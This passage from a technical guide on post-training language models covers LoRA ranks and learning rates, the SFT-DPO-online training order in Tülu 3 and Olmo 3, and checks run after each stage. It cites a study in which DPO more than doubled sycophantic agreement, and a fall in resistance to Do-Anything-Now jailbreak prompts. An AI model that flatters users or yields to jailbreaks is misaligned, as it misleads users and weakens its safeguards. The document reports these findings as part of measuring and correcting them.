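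The original LoRA experiments adapted only the attention matrices, but adapting the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the parameters, matters more. In Thinking Machines' SFT runs on Llama 3.1 8B, rank-256 adapters on attention alone did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward layers alone, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. Adapting attention as well as the feed-forward layers brought no further gain. Adapting every matrix is still a safe default, because it doesn't require knowing which layers matter for the task.

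The factor of ten for the learning rate comes from experiments. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave 9.8, and reinforcement learning experiments gave a similar ratio. It has no theoretical explanation yet. One derivation predicts the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which would be 64 for a width of 4,096 and $\alpha = 32$. Thinking Machines suggest a factor of about 15 for runs of up to about 100 steps, based on preliminary evidence. Because $B$ starts at zero, changes to $A$ matter little at first, and a short run ends before they have much effect.

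None of these experiments measured the ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning with DPO. A first search with LoRA could cover learning rates from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, ten times the range that Gorbatovski and colleagues searched. The developer should also watch for likelihood displacement during that search.

For SFT, the number of answer tokens gives a rough estimate of the rank an adapter needs. Language datasets typically contain about 1 bit of information per token, as measured by the model's loss. On an 8-billion-parameter model, each unit of rank adds 2.7 million parameters, which can store about 5.5 million bits. A dataset with 30 million answer tokens would therefore need a rank of about 6, and one with 1 billion tokens would need a rank of about 180. These figures assume that the adapter has to memorise the whole dataset, so they probably overstate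 the rank needed to learn general behaviour.

An experiment by the AI company Baseten (2025) roughly fits this estimate. Baseten trained models to write clinical notes of about 1,000 tokens each. With 30,000 examples, or about 30 million answer tokens, adapters of rank 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning, while those of rank 8 and above kept up. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation is crude and depends on model size.

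For reinforcement learning with one score per response, adapter ranks of 8 to 32 provide ample capacity and are well below the ranks that failed on the DeepMath problems. Hugging Face's guide to Thinking Machines' work suggests ranks of 1 to 32 for reinforcement learning and 256 for SFT. It also recommends batches smaller than 32, but the original experiments do not establish that cut-off. Testing two batch sizes with the same number of updates is more reliable.

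The loss curve helps distinguish too low a rank from a bad learning rate. If the rank is too low, the loss usually matches that of a higher-rank run at first and then falls more slowly. If both runs are poor from the start, the learning rate is the more likely cause. In reinforcement learning, a reward that never rises may also mean that the policy almost never produces a good answer. In that case, easier prompts or some SFT would help, but a higher rank would not.

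### Forgetting and intruder dimensions

"Forgets less" in Biderman and colleagues' title describes the models they trained and isn't guaranteed for others. When an adapter learns less of the new task, there is also less opportunity for it to damage old abilities, so a fair comparison measures forgetting in models that perform equally well on the new task.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can perform equally well but produce different weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods at similar accuracy on six classification tasks, using RoBERTa-base, a small language model. A weight matrix is a sum of components, each with a direction and a strength. After full fine-tuning, the strongest components still resembled those of the pretrained model. LoRA added strong components, which the researchers called intruder dimensions, in new directions nearly perpendicular to each of the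 old ones. According to Alderete and colleagues, Shuttleworth and colleagues showed that these components cause forgetting.

A direction can be new even if it is a mix of the matrix's old directions. An equal mix of 100 old directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each. A low-rank update may produce such a direction because it has to make the whole change with few directions, so each must be strong. Inputs unrelated to the new task can then trigger part of the change.

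The existence of intruder dimensions is compatible with Biderman and colleagues' result. LoRA may cause less forgetting on average than full fine-tuning, but more than it would without intruder dimensions. This comparison could also differ between a small classifier and a chat model with 8 billion parameters.

One reinforcement learning result favours adapters. Kazakov and Javat trained models on the hard DeepMath problems, then tested them on 60 competition problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. LoRA at rank 16 scored 9.95% and full fine-tuning scored 1.35%, although the two had done about equally well on DeepMath. The paper doesn't report the model's AIME score before this training, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning damaged an existing ability or merely failed to improve it. Each method was also trained only once.

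Even when the adapter's rank is low, a developer still needs to test old abilities by comparing several checkpoints of the LoRA run with the SFT model on the same questions about general knowledge, coding and refusals. If the scores fall, she can use an earlier checkpoint or retrain with a lower learning rate. She can also multiply the finished adapter by a number such as 0.8 and test again without further training.

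## Combining the methods in one training pipeline

Developers of general-purpose models usually run SFT, offline preference training and online training in turn, with each stage starting from the model that the previous one produced. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, has documented this process especially fully for its Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models, releasing the training data, the code and the model after every stage.

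*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) starts from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models and applies SFT, then DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs, then PPO on mathematics problems and instructions whose answers a program can check. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) keeps this order but starts from its own pretrained models and replaces PPO with a version of GRPO. Its Think models write out long reasoning before they answer.

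The table compares these pipelines with InstructGPT, which had no offline preference stage. All three trained every weight in every stage. The scores are averages over twelve tests for Tülu 3 and a different set of ten for Olmo 3, so they show progress within each pipeline but can't be compared between the two.

| Pipeline | Stage | Who wrote the responses | Judge | Training data | Result after the stage |
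|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT 175B (2022) | SFT | Contractors | None | 13,000 prompts | – |
| | PPO | The policy | Reward model trained on human rankings | 31,000 prompts | Preferred to the SFT model 73% of the time |
| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | SFT | People and other models | None | 939,000 prompts | 60.6 |
| | DPO | Other models, plus the SFT model in some pairs | GPT-4o | 271,000 pairs | 64.7 |
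| | PPO | The policy | Checking programs | 30,000 prompts | 65.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | SFT | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | None | 2.3 million examples | 70.1 |
| | DPO | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B | None; the larger model's response counts as better | 200,000 pairs | 72.7 |
| | GRPO variant | The policy | Checking programs, and Qwen3 32B for chat | 105,000 prompts | 74.1 |

DPO brought 4.1 of the 4.5 points that Tülu 3 8B's average score gained after SFT. AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, accounts for 1.8 of those points, but scores for mathematics, truthfulness and instruction following also rose by 8 to 11 points each. Coding and safety scores fell. The PPO stage raised the model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 84.3 to 87.6 but barely changed its average. The 70-billion-parameter model's average did not change.

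Olmo 3's DPO stage is unusual because nobody judged the individual responses. For each prompt, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. DPO on these pairs raised a development model's average score from 70.3 to 72.9, while plain SFT on the chosen responses lowered it to 64.5. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned from better examples than the chosen responses, so imitating them made it worse. The model still learned from the contrast with much weaker responses. Pairs from other models can therefore work well if the gap in quality is wide.

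### Why offline training usually comes first

SFT comes before online training because, as Zhao and colleagues argue, outside responses can introduce behaviour that the policy would hardly ever produce by itself. That doesn't explain why DPO should come between them. Ettinger and colleagues tested that with the 7-billion-parameter Think model:

| | No online stage | After 1,000 steps of online training |
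|---|---|---|
| Starting from the SFT model | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| Starting from the DPO model | 72.7 | 74.1 |

The best result came from using all three stages. Online training added 1.8 points to the SFT model and 1.4 to the DPO model, so Ettinger and colleagues' claim that it brings greater improvements after DPO is true of the final score but not of the increase. The scores also come from single runs. More importantly, none of the four models had DPO after online training, so although the experiment is good evidence for including DPO, it doesn't show that DPO has to come before online training.

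Other results also suggest that a DPO model is a good starting point for online training. When Ettinger and colleagues allowed several attempts at each AIME competition problem, the DPO model solved more problems at least once than the SFT model, which gives online training more correct solutions to reinforce. In the Tülu 3 experiments, training from the SFT model reached the same reward on GSM8K as training from the DPO model, but with a larger KL divergence from the starting point. Lambert and colleagues found that starting from the stronger model usually led to better results on test problems.

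The more practical reason is that online training takes more compute. The final online run for Tülu 3 8B took 65 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 10 hours for DPO. The gap can be wider for reasoning models, whose responses are much longer. Olmo 3's responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens during online training, and the 7B run used about 14 times as much compute to generate them as to update the weights. It therefore makes sense to get whatever improvement a fixed dataset can provide before training online.

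A later training stage can also undo the effects of an earlier one. After releasing Olmo 3 Think 32B, the Allen Institute for AI continued the model's online training for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and called the result Olmo 3.1. The table shows results from five of the tests.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Online, 750 steps | Online, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
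| IFBench, instructions with checkable constraints | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| PopQA, little-known facts | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Mathematics, instruction following and safety improved greatly, but the chat score fell back to its level before DPO. It fell even though the online stage included chat prompts with an AI judge, which had kept the chat score up in the 7B run. A developer who cares most about conversation might prefer the checkpoint at 750 steps, or even the DPO model.

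### Pipelines that leave out a stage

InstructGPT went straight from SFT to online training because DPO did not yet exist. Lambert and colleagues later compared DPO with PPO trained against a reward model, using the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower. PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so PPO used about 14 times as much machine time. They had not tuned the reward model and acknowledge that PPO might do better with more work. They kept DPO for preference training and used PPO only where a program could check the answers.

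Some reasoning models have no preference stage. According to Ettinger and colleagues, OpenThoughts3 and s1 were trained with only SFT, while SmolLM3 had SFT and a DPO-type stage but no online training. The Olmo 3 results suggest that preference training is useful even for a model built for mathematics, at least when the paired answers differ in the quality of their reasoning. Many researchers had seen little use for it in such models because they regarded it as a way to make answers more pleasing.

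For research, the institute also trained Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which skips both SFT and DPO and begins online training from the pretrained model. Other groups had run such experiments on models whose pretraining data was secret, so they could not rule out that the model had already seen the test problems. With Olmo 3, researchers can search the pretraining data and remove any overlapping problems from the training set.

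The three-stage order was still in use in 2026, when *WildTrace*, a study of methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, repeated each stage on Olmo 3 7B models. Its DPO stage ran on eight GPUs.

### What companies disclose

Most companies publish far less about their pipelines. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had public post-training data. Even companies that release a model's weights often release only the final version. For example, the pretrained model behind Qwen 3 32B is not public.

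Technical reports on closed models often name the general methods and give test scores but omit the data, the settings and the models saved between stages. Without these, outsiders can't work out what each stage contributed or check whether the test questions were in the training data. It is reasonable to guess that closed laboratories combine similar stages, but the public evidence on stage order comes mainly from open models with at most a few hundred billion parameters.

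Access to the intermediate models matters for safety research too. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B models agree with a user's claim when they shouldn't. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after online training. Researchers could not have traced the increase to the DPO stage from the final model alone.

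### A constructed example

A hypothetical team has an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, 60,000 preference pairs written by other models, and one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. It wants a better general assistant and can pay people for only a few hundred comparisons.

The team should start with offline DPO because the team already has the preference pairs and each run is short. At the speed of the Tülu 3 run, training on 60,000 pairs of similar length would take about 2.2 hours, so the team could try nine settings in 20 hours.

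That search matters. Lambert and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training an early Tülu 3 SFT model on UltraFeedback, whose responses also came from other models. The SFT model's average score was 55.7.

| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only two of the eleven runs beat the SFT model. Both used length-normalised DPO, which divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. Plain DPO was tried with only one setting, so these results aren't good evidence against it. The number of passes through the pairs made a large difference. With the best settings, one pass gave 57.3 and three passes gave 53.4.

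The team could therefore begin with one pass of length-normalised DPO, using Lambert and colleagues' $\beta$ of 5 and learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. It should also try higher learning rates, since *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 models needed much higher rates than the Llama-based recipe.

If the stored responses are improbable under the SFT model, the usual advice is to run more SFT on the chosen responses first. The Olmo 3 experiment shows that this can make the model worse. The team should test the new SFT model before training it further, and return to the old one if the new one is worse.

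**Adapter or full training.** Full training of this model takes about 128 GB plus activations, and the machine has 640 GB. With the reference model's log-probabilities stored in advance, memory is no reason to use LoRA here, and full training has produced better results for DPO at this size. One LoRA run with its own learning rate is still worth doing for comparison. If it does equally well, the team should keep the adapter, because an online stage also needs memory to generate responses on the same machine. With 24 GB GPUs, the machine would have only 192 GB, and LoRA would be the better first choice.

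Once a DPO model has passed its checks, the team should use it to generate one new set of preference pairs. For example, it could sample four responses to each of 20,000 prompts, have a reward model or another language model judge the 80,000 responses, and keep the pairs in which one response is clearly better. The team should first check that the judge agrees reasonably well with the few hundred human comparisons.

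These prompts should be new. When Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by making more pairs from the same prompts, the average score hardly changed. Adding prompts helped, as did including responses from the SFT model. The choice among strong AI judges mattered less. DPO models trained on labels from five judges had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3.

If the second DPO model beats the first in 58% of 500 comparisons, the improvement is probably real, because the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. Online training, which uses fresher responses, may then improve the model further. A 52% win rate would give little reason to move online, since it is within the margin of error of an even split.

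A clear gain justifies going further, but the next step depends on the model's remaining weaknesses. If the model still fails at mathematics or at instructions with exact constraints, online training with a program that checks its answers is worth several days of machine time. To prepare, the team can sample eight answers to each problem and discard any problem that the model solves six or more times, much as Ettinger and colleagues did. If the model solves almost none of the rest, it needs easier problems or more SFT.

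If the weakness is in tone or helpfulness, semi-online DPO is a better fit, since it came close to fully online training in the earlier comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and another eight to generate responses. A team with only eight GPUs in total would have to alternate between training and generation, so it would gain a lot from switching less often.

### Checks after each stage

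The team should choose its tests before the first run and give every new model the same ones. Evaluation took 10% to 20% of the compute during the development of Olmo 3, so the team should set aside compute for it. On each test, the team compares the new model with the one from the previous stage.

| Check | How to do it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Compare answers to 500 unseen prompts, using a judge that labelled no training data | The new model wins less than about 54% |
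| Length | Repeat the comparison with answers of similar length | The lead disappears |
| KL divergence | Measure drift from the original SFT model on the new model's own responses | It rises while the judge's rating stays flat |
| Earlier abilities | Test mathematics, coding and general knowledge | A fall larger than the test's normal variation |
| Refusals and safety | Use harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, and harmless requests that look harmful | More harmful answers, or more needless refusals |

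Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments are a good example to follow for the first two checks. The team selected each checkpoint using the training reward model's length-normalised scores on about 470 held-out prompts, but used judges that had played no part in training for the final evaluation.

Comparing only answers of similar length requires a large sample. If 200 of the 500 pairs qualify, the margin of error grows to about 7 percentage points. With a win rate of 53%, the team would then need more prompts to tell whether the model had improved or just become wordier.

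Measuring drift across the whole pipeline requires computing KL divergence against the same reference model at every stage. Each stage normally uses its starting model as the new reference, which resets the measured drift to zero. A model can therefore stay close to its reference in three successive stages and still end up far from the SFT model. In the Tülu 3 experiments with verifiable rewards, models that drifted more typically had lower average scores across all tests, even when they had improved at the target skill.

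Small falls in test scores may be due to chance. When Ettinger and colleagues repeated their tests on the same models, the standard deviation was about 0.2 points on MMLU but 1.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A two-point fall is almost certainly more than test noise on MMLU, but may be only noise on GPQA. The team should also keep a few tests unused until the end, as Lambert and colleagues did, because repeatedly making choices based on the same tests gradually fits the model to them.

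Safety needs separate scores for each kind of request, because an average can hide most of the decline on one of them. Tülu 3 8B's overall safety score fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after online training. On Do-Anything-Now, a test with 300 attempts to trick the model into answering harmful requests, the model's score fell from 88.3 to 69.7 and then 62.0. Its score on XSTest, which includes many harmless requests that look dangerous, rose slightly.

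A drop like the one on Do-Anything-Now should stop the next stage from starting, even if the independent judge strongly prefers the new model. Tülu 3's online stage rewarded correct mathematics and instruction following, so nothing in it would have taught the model to refuse again. A drop can be acceptable if the next stage trains the ability that declined. Olmo 3 Think 7B's score on IFEval, another test of checkable instructions, dropped from 77.9 to 75.9 after DPO, then rose to 88.2 after an online stage that rewarded following such instructions.

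When a check fails, the team should return to the last good model and look at the data before changing the algorithm. In the sycophancy study, training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on pairs from a large and a small model. To restore lost refusals, the team could remove pairs in which both responses refuse, or add pairs that contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, then repeat the 2.2-hour DPO run.
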